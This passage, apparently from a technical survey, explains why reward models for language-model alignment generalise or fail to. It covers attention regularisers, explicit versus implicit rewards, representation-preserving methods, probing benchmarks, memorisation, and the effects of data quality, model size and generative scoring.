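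Suppose four relevant tokens have scores of 0, 0, 0 and 4 for both responses, in a network with one layer. The average is 1 and the standard deviation about 1.73, so the added terms come to $-0.5 + 0.35 = -0.15$. Scores of 1 for every token have the same average and no spread, which gives −0.5, a lower loss. Without the second term, the network could satisfy the first by concentrating on a few words that happen to be useful in the training data. (The paper describes these scores as softmax attention, but its formula gives the raw scores before the softmax turns them into shares. Raising every raw score equally would leave the shares unchanged.)

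On four sets of comparisons from other sources, AttnRM raised average accuracy from 58.80% to 60.74%. WARM, which does nothing specific to attention, reached 60.05%. When GPT-4o compared policies trained on the different rewards, AttnRM's advantage over the standard reward model was largest in summarisation, with 62 wins and 29 losses in 100 comparisons, compared with 38 wins and 22 losses in helpful dialogue. This fits the claim about focus, because judging a summary requires the original text.

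The evidence that it matters which parts of the prompt receive attention is weaker. On unfamiliar prompts, a version that raised attention across the whole prompt won 62.8% of its decided comparisons with the standard model, while a version that raised attention on the segments GPT-4o selected as relevant won 65.1%. On familiar prompts, the figures were 57.5% and 63.8%. With about 100 prompts per dataset, differences of this size could be due to chance.

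Other researchers take the desired attention from a second network or from human reading:

- **Interaction distillation.** A typical reward model reads from left to right and processes the two responses separately. Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, trains it to copy the attention of a smaller network that reads both responses together and in both directions. Average accuracy on six out-of-distribution tests rose from 64.83% to 68.08%. The benefit seems to depend on what the smaller network has learned. On two of the tests, copying one that had not practised judging how sentences relate gave 56.5%, about the same as ordinary training (56.7%), while copying one that had gave 58.1%.
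- **Gaze.** Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, give the reward model an estimate of how long a person would look at each word, and spread this time over neighbouring words, because readers also take in text beside the point they are looking at. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 69.23% to 74.81%. The comparison model also received reading times, so the gain comes from spreading them. Another network predicts the times from the text alone, so they reflect ordinary reading and may not pick out what matters when someone compares two answers.

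### Attention weights and what the reward depends on

A word can get high attention and still have little effect on the reward. An attention layer multiplies a vector of information from each token by that token's attention weight, then adds up the results. Suppose a punctuation mark gets a weight of 0.9 and the word "office" gets 0.1, and at full weight their vectors would add 0 and 5 to the reward. The punctuation mark then contributes nothing and "office" contributes 0.5. Earlier layers can also move information between tokens, so the final token can use a word's content without attending to that word.

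Dou and colleagues found that the prompt received between 5% and 22% of the attention across the layers they plot, which they describe as insufficient. But the response received only 6% to 20%, even though it clearly has a large effect on the reward. Most of the attention went to two markers, one at the start of the input and one between the prompt and the response. The second marker comes after the prompt, so it may carry information that earlier layers gathered from the prompt.

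They also report that the model gave the prompt more attention when it judged correctly. However, the plotted values add up to 1 within the prompt for both correct and incorrect judgements, so they show how the model divided its attention among parts of the prompt, but not how much the prompt received in total.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the effect of deleting the word. The weights often had little relation to either. Jain and Wallace also found many very different sets of attention weights that left a model's prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if attention to quite different words gives the same answer, a map of the original weights doesn't explain that answer.

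Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had found the alternative weights by altering them separately for each input, as if they were independent of the rest of the network, whereas a real network computes attention for every input with the same parameters. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) summarises their results as showing that the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. Attention can therefore still provide useful clues, but it needs checking against other evidence.

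*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models told not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, attention to the key words in the instruction was almost the same whether or not the model obeyed. The forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded, and the words "Do not" received 0.6% either way.

The strongest evidence that reward models neglect prompts comes from tests that change the input and measure the effect on the reward or ranking, not from attention weights. These tests delete text, reverse a scenario, change the numbers in a question or swap prompts. The deletion test still has a problem, which is that relevant text tends to come last. The reversed scenarios and Shen and colleagues' matched prompts avoid it because the right answer changes with the prompt.

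AttnRM's gains on other datasets show that its added terms can help a reward model generalise, but not that the model depends more on the relevant text. One of Dou and colleagues' edited conversations suggests that it does. When they changed the topic from healthy eating to environmental impact, the reward for the original meal-planning advice fell from 2.89 to 1.57 with AttnRM, but only from 3.06 to 2.91 with the standard model. However, this example is hand-picked and compares rewards across prompts. Dou and colleagues report the reversed-scenario test only for the standard model. Running it on AttnRM would show directly whether the prompt has more influence on its preferences.

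## The internal representation as the source of generalisation

The words or pixels a reward model uses affect the reward only through the representation, the vector of activations just before the output. Generalisation may therefore come from the representation instead. A language model learns from a vast amount of text before preference training, and it tends to give passages with similar meanings similar representations. If the last layer then learns to give one good answer a high reward, other answers with nearby representations get higher rewards too. A reward model could therefore judge a paraphrase correctly without any training for invariance, because pretraining had already placed the paraphrase's representation close to the original's.

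*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) provides the best evidence for this account by comparing explicit and implicit reward models. Both start from the same language model and are trained on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward. The explicit model applies a linear layer to the representation, while the implicit model derives the reward from the probability that the language model gives to the response. Implicit models usually rank new responses less accurately.

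### One training step

Suppose the earlier layers stay fixed and only the weights $w$ of the last layer change. As explained earlier, a gradient step on a preference pair then shifts $w$ by $\eta\,(1-p)\,(h^+ - h^-)$, where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses, $p$ is the predicted probability of the human choice and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A new response with representation $\bar h$ has a reward of $w \cdot \bar h$, so the same step changes it by

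$$\Delta \bar r = \eta\,(1-p)\;\bar h \cdot (h^+ - h^-).$$

This formula uses the new response's representation, not its words. The new response's reward goes up if its representation is more aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one, and down if it is less aligned.

For example, let the chosen response be at (1, 0) and the rejected one at (0, 1), so their difference is (1, −1). If the model currently rates them equally, $p$ is 0.5, and with $\eta = 0.2$ the factor multiplying the difference is 0.1. The step raises the reward of the chosen response by 0.1 and lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount. A paraphrase of the chosen response at (0.9, 0.1) has an inner product of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ with the difference, so its reward rises by 0.08, even if it shares no words with the chosen response. The reward of a paraphrase of the rejected response at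 (0.2, 0.8) falls by 0.06.

The formula also explains some failures. If a fluent but wrong answer has the representation (0.7, 0.3), the step raises its reward by 0.04. The step raises the reward of any answer that is nearby in the representation, whether or not people would consider it similar in quality.

### Rewards that follow the tokens

An implicit reward model compares the trained language model $\pi$ with the version it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

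$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Raising the reward of a response therefore means making its exact tokens more probable. Probabilities add up to 1, so other tokens become less probable, including those that mean the same thing.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, "Yes" with probability 0.4 and "Sure", "No" and "Nope" with 0.2 each, and a person prefers "Yes" to "No". If only the output layer changes, a small step raises the raw score for "Yes" by one unit, lowers the score for "No" by one unit and leaves the other two unchanged. The log-probability of each answer changes by the change in its own score minus the probability-weighted average change, which is $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$. "Yes" therefore gains 0.8 units, "No" loses 1.2, and "Sure" and "Nope" each lose 0.2. The reward for "Sure" falls even though it means "Yes", and it is still tied with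 the reward for "Nope". An explicit reward model would separate "Sure" from "Nope" if "Sure" lay near "Yes" in the representation and "Nope" lay near "No".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for single-token responses and fixed representations, if both kinds of model can fit the training data. The implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen responses stays at exactly 50%, however long it trains. How well the explicit model generalises depends on the representation. It eventually ranks an unseen pair correctly whenever the direction that best separates the chosen training responses from the rejected ones also ranks that pair correctly.

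In longer responses, the effect adds up over every pair of tokens, one from the new response and one from the training responses. Identical tokens tend to move the new response's reward in the same direction as the training response's, while different but interchangeable tokens tend to move it in the opposite direction. Training on a good answer can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of that answer.

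This happened in a controlled experiment whose prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The four chosen responses expressed agreement and the four rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The researchers trained all the layers here, so the result doesn't depend on the assumption of fixed representations.

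### Checking a route without finding one

Other researchers had suggested a different reason for the weakness of implicit models. Because such a model raises the probability of correct answers, it might have to learn to write them, which is often harder than recognising them.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without becoming much more likely to generate them. It can give every correct answer at least $\delta$ more reward than every wrong one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. If the original language model generates a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained one can recognise correct answers perfectly and still generate one only about seven times in a billion.

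One experiment tested whether implicit reward models generalise worse because generating answers is harder than checking them. It used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A route is easy to check, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. Each prompt described a network, the chosen response was a valid route and the rejected response was an invalid one. On new networks, accuracy was 0.980 for the explicit model and 0.993 for the implicit model. Yet the implicit model generated no correct routes, even for the networks in its training data. The difficulty of generating answers therefore can't explain why implicit models generalise worse.

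Two other differences between the models don't explain the gap either. An implicit reward depends on the representations at every token, not just the last, and it subtracts the original model's log-probability. Training explicit models on the representations at all tokens didn't remove the gap, and neither did dropping the original model from the implicit reward.

### Where the advantage ends

The researchers then trained both kinds of reward model on ordinary datasets, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows their average ranking accuracy.

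| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

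Explicit models do better when the wording changes, as the account predicts, but they still lose almost nine points when GPT-4.1 paraphrases the responses or translates them into French or Spanish. Nearby representations therefore give only partial protection. The 98.8% on RewardBench may also be partly due to format, because correct solutions in that test always have a boxed answer.

The account doesn't explain the third row, where implicit models trained on chat beat explicit ones by ten points on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues suggest that other factors affect generalisation, and leave the question open. A good representation is also not enough without training pairs that show which differences in it matter. In the last row, reward models trained on mathematics were no better than guessing on chat and code, although they came from language models whose representations can support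 judgements about chat.

### Keeping what pretraining learned

If a reward model generalises because of its pretrained representation, developers might do best to leave that representation unchanged. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* by freezing a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and training only a small network on top. They compared this approach with ordinary training, an ensemble of three reward models, and their own method, GRM. The figures are accuracies on held-out pairs from the training source, Unified-Feedback, and on two other preference datasets.

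| Training pairs | Method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Frozen representation | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Frozen representation | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
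| 40,000 | Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The frozen representation did worst everywhere, and ten times as much data hardly helped. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the account, in which pretraining alone explains generalisation. The result may depend on which network is frozen, because Razin and colleagues point to other reward models that performed competitively with a frozen network.

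Ordinary training can also damage the representation. The last layer starts with random weights, and the gradient that reaches the representation points along those weights. The first training steps therefore push chosen and rejected responses apart in a more or less arbitrary direction. GRM limits this by keeping the layer that predicts the next word alongside the new reward layer, and training both on the same representation:

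$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{preference}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}.$$

The most reliable version of $L_{\text{text}}$ falls as the language model gives the preferred response a higher probability. The representation therefore has to stay useful for generating text as well as scoring it.

GRM improved accuracy much more on HHH-Alignment than on data from the training source. On HHH-Alignment, GRM with 40,000 pairs did better than ordinary training with 400,000. The pattern was similar on RewardBench, where GRM raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average from 68.2% to 78.3% with the smaller dataset and from 76.3% to 79.5% with the larger one. This fits the idea that GRM preserves information that a small set of preference pairs can't supply. But the text loss also trains the network on the preferred responses, so some of the gain may come from this extra training signal.

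Another version of GRM uses the loss of an implicit reward model as the text loss. With 400,000 pairs it reached 79.2% on HHH-Alignment, almost as high as the standard version, but with 40,000 pairs it reached only 71.6%. So training the shared layers on a loss that follows tokens didn't prevent the explicit reward from generalising. The weakness of implicit models probably lies mainly in how they compute the reward rather than in their representations.

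Le and colleagues penalise changes to the representation directly. In their experiments, a small reward model (the teacher) labels preference pairs, and a larger one (the student) learns from those imperfect labels. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student's original network and adds the average squared distance between the two sets of activations to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{y_a,\, y_b\}} \frac{1}{d\,T_y} \sum_{t} \lVert h_t(y) - h_t^{\text{ref}}(y) \rVert^2 .$$

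Here $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the two responses, $T_y$ is the number of tokens in a response, $t$ indexes those tokens and $d$ is the number of activations per token. The table shows how many percentage points an 8-billion-parameter Llama student gained over its teacher after training on HelpSteer3.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
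| Stopping training early | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Keeping the network's weights near their original values | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Anchoring middle layers | 2.1 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| Anchoring the last layer | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every method that limits change to the network improved results on the two unfamiliar datasets, which supports the idea that training on one source discards something useful. However, the weakest of the three anchoring strengths worked best, and frozen networks did poorly. This suggests that a reward model's representation needs to change, but not too much.

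Anchoring did not always help. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored about the same as its teacher on Anthropic Helpful without anchoring, but 2.6 points lower with it. Changing the anchoring strength or the layer did not produce a gain.

The average benefit was also small relative to the total accuracy gap. On unfamiliar datasets, ordinary students fell 6.37 points short of the best accuracy that the larger model could reach, and anchored students fell 5.45 short. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 and 0.23 points of these gaps to the teacher's labels. The other 5.22 points are common to both groups and remain even with the datasets' own labels. Anchoring therefore seems to have removed most of the harm from imperfect labels, but not the difficulty of moving from one dataset to another.

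### Keeping the representation from spreading out

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, locate the problem in the length of the representation vector rather than its content. The reward gap between two responses is the product of three quantities:

$$\Delta r = \lVert w \rVert \cdot \lVert h^+ - h^- \rVert \cdot \cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the weights and the difference in representation. The researchers found that $\lVert w \rVert$ stays close to 1 during training. The model can therefore widen the gap only by turning the difference towards the weights or by making it longer. Suppose the difference has a length of 2 and the cosine is 0.5, so the gap is 1. Doubling the length doubles the gap, but the model is no better at telling which response is good. Hong and colleagues suggest that representations of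 very uneven length then give unfamiliar responses extreme and unreliable rewards.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, penalises the square of the average reward in each batch of $B$ training pairs:

$$L_{\text{BSR}} = \Big(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_i^+ + r_i^-\big)\Big)^2 .$$

If a batch contains two pairs with rewards of 5 and 3, and 1 and −1, the average is 2 and the penalty is 4. Differentiating the penalty gives the average reward of the batch, so every response in the batch gets the same push. Hong and colleagues say that the penalty pulls in each extreme reward, and their gradient formula includes each response's own reward. A pair with unusually high rewards does raise the average of every batch it appears in, so over many batches training pulls it down more than the others. The penalty doesn't directly limit the gap within a pair, since rewards of 10 and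 −10 cancel out.

In their measurements, the penalty did make the lengths of the representations much more even. Their explanation is also supported by the finding that a loss that pushes chosen and rejected rewards even further apart was consistently less accurate than ordinary training. But a loss that removed the effect of magnitude altogether also did worse than ordinary training, so length seems to carry some useful information.

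In the generalisation tests, a separate reward model provided the correct rankings. Agreement with them was measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On new prompts, an ordinary reward model scored 0.705 when the responses came from the language models that had written its training data, but only 0.587 when they came from other language models. New response styles therefore reduced agreement substantially, on top of any effect of the new prompts. The regularised reward models agreed best with the correct rankings in all four combinations of familiar or new prompts and familiar or new language models.

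The results on RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect responses, are less favourable. With the strongest penalty, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on Hard pairs but fell from 74.0% to 72.5% on Normal pairs and from 88.4% to 81.9% on Easy pairs. The average barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. The penalty therefore made the model rely less on elaborate style without improving its judgement of content. A policy trained on the regularised reward wrote answers that were 40% shorter and won 7% more often on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0.

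Hong and colleagues also calculated the effective rank of the representations, which is roughly the number of independent directions they spread over. The ordinary model's effective rank was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, while the regularised model's was about 33.5 on both. Ordinary training had compressed the training examples into fewer directions, but this compression did not extend to new examples. The two models had almost the same effective rank on the new data, so the ordinary model had not lost the extra directions altogether.

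### Discarding information

GRM and ANCHOR try to preserve information, but InfoRM deliberately discards it. It passes the representation through an information bottleneck, which in its general form trains a compressed representation $z$ to maximise

$$I(z;\,\text{label}) - \beta\, I(z;\,\text{input}).$$

$I$ is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours information that predicts which response people preferred, and the second penalises all information about the input. Details that don't help to predict the labels should therefore disappear from the representation.

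The two approaches conflict over features whose importance can't be determined from the training data. Suppose a third number in the representation records whether an answer is in a formal style. The chosen response is (1, 0, 1), the rejected one is (0, 1, 0), and the difference is (1, −1, 1). A bad but formal answer at (0.1, 0.9, 1) has an inner product of 0.2 with this difference, so training on the pair raises its reward. Without the third number, the inner product would be −0.8 and the reward would fall, so discarding style helps here. If the third number instead recorded whether a medical answer mentions side effects, the calculation would be the same, but discarding that number would remove information about something people want.

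A bottleneck can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the labels to determine which information is relevant. In this example, any one of the three numbers predicts the label, so the bottleneck can retain the least information by keeping one and dropping the other two, and the one it keeps may be style. The comparisons with CausalRM suggest that InfoRM loses both kinds of information. A stock phrase misled InfoRM much less than it misled a standard reward model, but InfoRM also missed far more wrong final answers.

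Preserving the pretrained representation has the opposite weakness, because language models encode style, length and tone as well as meaning, and the last layer can use whatever remains. In the experiments on reworded answers, only a small group of sparse features was unstable, which suggests that discarding a few features would be better than compressing everything. The accuracy gains of GRM and ANCHOR don't show whether their reward models rely less on such features.

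The best choice probably depends on the preference data. If the data are scarce or the labels unreliable, pretraining is a better guide to which answers are alike, and GRM and ANCHOR helped most in these cases. If the data contain many examples in which a misleading feature goes with the worse answer, the model can learn from the labels to discard that feature.

### Asking for several ratings

Richer labels can reduce this conflict. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one representation to predict both which response people prefer and how they rate each response on several attributes. In the example above, a representation that kept only style could predict the preference, but it could not predict correctness ratings if some formal answers were wrong.

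Zhang and colleagues report that leading methods against reward hacking struggle on data from outside the training source, and that the additional ratings help. Training a model to predict these ratings makes its preference score harder to exploit. Learning from preferences also improves the predicted ratings, enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to beat a 70-billion-parameter one. However, detailed ratings are scarce, and the method can only protect attributes that someone has rated.

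### Are the important features there?

All these methods assume something about what the representation contains. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, test what it contains with a benchmark called MRMBench. They freeze the reward model and, for each of six properties of a response, train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the property from the representation. The easy version of each task has two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a third label in between. The table compares GPM, the best 8-billion-parameter reward model they list, with a baseline reward model built on the same Llama model.

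| Property | Easy: GPM | Easy: baseline | Hard: GPM | Hard: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 75.6% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 66.3% | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 69.4% | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 67.0% | 68.6% | 67.6% |
| Complexity | 91.1% | 89.1% | 59.6% | 56.1% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% | 63.0% | 61.9% |

The probe easily detects harmlessness in GPM's representation but often fails to separate correct, partly correct and incorrect answers. This is a problem for the view that generalisation comes from the representation, because correctness is often what matters most, and a linear reward layer can only use information that is linearly decodable from the representation.

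The high scores for complexity are less impressive than they look. Five other reward models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, all score 90.9% on the easy version. Such close agreement on 1,038 test responses suggests that their probes gave nearly every response the more common label.

The comparison between models is clearer for harmlessness. UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B both scored 54.5% on the easy version, close to guessing, while baseline reward models of the same sizes scored 78.1% and 68.7%. Reward models of similar size can therefore differ greatly in the information available from their representations.

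Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models, used each to train a policy, and compared the probes' accuracy with how often the policy's answers won against those of the starting model. The correlation was above 0.8 for every property. But the ten reward models differed in the amount of preference data (from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs) and the size of the language model. More data or a larger model could improve both the probes' accuracy and the policies, even if the encoded properties don't make the policies better.

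A probe also learns its own weights, so it can detect a property that the reward does not depend on. Testing for dependence requires changing the property and measuring the effect on the reward.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the position of a response's representation affects how reliable its reward is. They clustered the representations of labelled responses and measured how far each new response lay from the nearest cluster centre. During policy training, they skipped any response beyond a fixed distance. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, against about 57% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of responses at random. These win rates come from a single training run. They interpret closeness to a harmlessness cluster as a sign that the reward relies on harmlessness, but distance shows only which labelled examples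 a response resembles. A response about bombs can lie near other responses about bombs even if the reward depends on length.

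## Training data, model size and reasoning as sources of generalisation

Better training data, a larger network or written reasoning may each help a reward model generalise without a penalty, a mask or a list of misleading features. Crome also changes the data, but its synthetic pairs target particular attributes. Other researchers use ordinary preference pairs and vary the number of pairs, who checks the labels, the network's size, or whether the model writes an assessment before giving a score.

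### What reward models memorise

A reward model can do well on its training pairs by learning rules that apply elsewhere or by memorising the pairs. To tell these apart, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured *counterfactual memorisation*. If $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that a reward model gives to the human choice, then

$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair in training data}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair held out}\,].$$

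If $p$ averages 0.9 when the pair is in the training data and 0.6 when it is held out, memorisation is 0.3. Averages of 0.5 and 0.2 give the same difference, so the researchers also analyse each average separately.

For each of two datasets, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and missing from the other five. About 58,000 pairs came from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment. The researchers kept or removed all of a person's conversations together. A held-out pair therefore comes from someone whose conversations the model was not trained on, and some of the measured memorisation may be knowledge of that person's tastes.

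Automatic classifiers then described each response with 84 features, such as its length, emotional tone, politeness and compliance with the request. A small network used the differences between the two responses in each pair, together with information about the raters and the conversation, to predict how much the reward models would memorise that pair. Its predictions explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

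First, memorisation was high for easy pairs, on which people expressed a strong preference. Training on such a pair greatly raised the probability of the human choice, but for held-out pairs, strength of preference made little difference to that probability. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a poor use of memory, because a good reward model would judge obvious cases by general rules and memorise only difficult ones. In PRISM, however, the training loss included the strength of each preference, so the loss itself may have produced part of this effect. The result for Community Alignment is more convincing because the reward models there never received preference strengths.

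The reward models also memorised traces of how each dataset was made. In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the responses, and the reward models favoured some of these language models over others. When people preferred the other response to one from a favoured model, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs but only moderately worse on pairs they had trained on. People tended to prefer the same language models, so recognising a model's style can help a reward model predict quality. However, it could mislead the reward model when a new language model writes in a similar style.

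In Community Alignment, where a single model wrote every response, memorisation was high for raters with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these raters had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or topics, and attribute the effect to recruitment. But education and recruitment coincide too closely for the data to separate their effects.

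The reward models relied too much on length and compliance when judging held-out pairs, while most forms of flattery had little effect. The models had to memorise exceptions, such as pairs in which people preferred a refusal or a one-word answer. For example, a pair whose preferred response is longer might score 0.95 in training and 0.85 when held out, while a pair whose preferred response is shorter might score 0.8 and 0.3. Memorisation is the difference between the two scores, which is 0.1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

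These results come from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A smaller set of runs on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with slightly more memorisation and hardly any improvement on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues don't extend their conclusions to models above 10 billion parameters. They trained for three passes through the data, although validation accuracy peaked after one, so reward models in ordinary use probably memorise less. The links between features and memorisation are correlations, and no experiment has yet tested them by changing the features.

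### More pairs and larger models

If reward models memorise exceptions because they see too few of them, more data should help. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WorldPM* with 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, labelled by users' votes. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with the same settings, so the comparisons isolate the effects of data quantity and model size fairly well. The table shows how the loss on tests from other sources changed with the number of training pairs.

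| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and off-topic answers | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Recognising correct answers in code, mathematics and other subjects | No improvement | Improved on some, worsened on others | Improved |
| Predicting the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

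Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. The second figure then rose steadily with more data, while the first stayed about the same. The model's choices also became less correlated with length, though they remained more correlated with it than people's choices were. So the model started with a simple rule, to prefer the longer answer, and needed many more examples to learn when that rule fails, which fits Verhoeven and colleagues' third finding. Here, though, accuracy on the exceptions improved on validation pairs not used in training, so the model must have learned something more general than the individual cases.

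Wang and colleagues suggest that the lack of progress on human and GPT-4 preferences is partly due to style. Their models became less inclined to favour long, heavily formatted answers, while some of the test labels favoured them. When they adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the human preferences, but extra training data still didn't help. Progress also stalled on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed guidelines and style had little effect, so style can explain only part of the result.

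The source of the data mattered more than its topic. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs scored 72.5% on RM-Bench when the pairs came from Stack Exchange and 60.7% when they came from Reddit. Training only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board gave 75.0%, and worked about as well as training on the full site for general human preferences. By contrast, Razin and colleagues' reward models, trained on correct and incorrect mathematics solutions, were no better than guessing on chat. Forum voters probably reward clear and relevant explanations as well as correct answers, so models trained on their votes may generalise better.

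Training on forum votes first also helped reward models that were later trained on ordinary preference data. When the later data was about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, training on forum votes first raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OffsetBias, a test with well-written but wrong answers, from 78.9% to 86.6%. With 800,000 pairs from another dataset, accuracy rose only from 83.4% to 85.7%.

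### Better labels

Extra data did not help in every study. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model, whereas adding checked pairs improved it steadily. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 pairs from the checked collection beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Language models labelled many public pairs, and these labels may be less informative than forum votes.

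People start the checking by labelling a small set of pairs using search engines, code execution and other tools. A reward model trains on the data so far, and its performance on the human-labelled set determines which pairs to check next. For each labelled pair the model ranks wrongly, the system retrieves up to eight similar unchecked pairs. For each pair it ranks correctly with probability $p$, the system retrieves $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is three when $p = 0.7$. Language models label the retrieved pairs after reading similar examples labelled by people. After eight rounds, the reward models and language models filter the remaining millions of pairs without further human work.

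Liu and colleagues tested which part of this process mattered by starting from the same reward model and changing only how they checked the new pairs. Checking by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3. The human-checked set was smaller than the unchecked one, so its advantage can't come from having more data.

The improvement also depended on the information and tools annotators had. In a separate test, the score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also received a description of what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 points when they could use the tools as well.

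The final Skywork models used 26 million checked pairs and the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Their results on RM-Bench allow several comparisons. In the benchmark's Hard pairs, the better response has the plainer style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, Llama 8B | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
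| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The first two models start from the same pretrained network, so new data and training settings account for the large improvement. The two Qwen3 models share their data and differ in size, and the larger one does better mainly on Hard pairs. The Llama and Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters also share their data but differ by 16 points on Hard pairs. This fits the idea that pretrained representations contribute to generalisation, although the comparison doesn't show which aspect of pretraining is responsible.

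Liu and colleagues also compared reward models built from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma network and found that variants with altered loss functions did no better on average than the original, though the closest was only 0.2 points behind. They limit the claim to this family of models. Even with good data, paraphrases could reverse many of the rankings that Skywork-Reward-V2's Llama model got right.

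### Writing an assessment before scoring

*Generative* reward models can reason in writing before they judge, for example by working through a calculation to decide which solution is right. The usual *scalar* models only output a number. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a generative model that first writes principles suited to the question, then critiques each response against them and scores it from 1 to 10. The model is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 if it gives the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise.

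Because the model can write a different assessment each time, its scores can be combined by voting, which means adding them up across several assessments. Suppose three assessments give two answers scores of 7 and 7, 8 and 6, and 6 and 7. The totals are 21 and 20, so the first answer wins. Running a scalar model repeatedly doesn't help, because it gives the same score every time.

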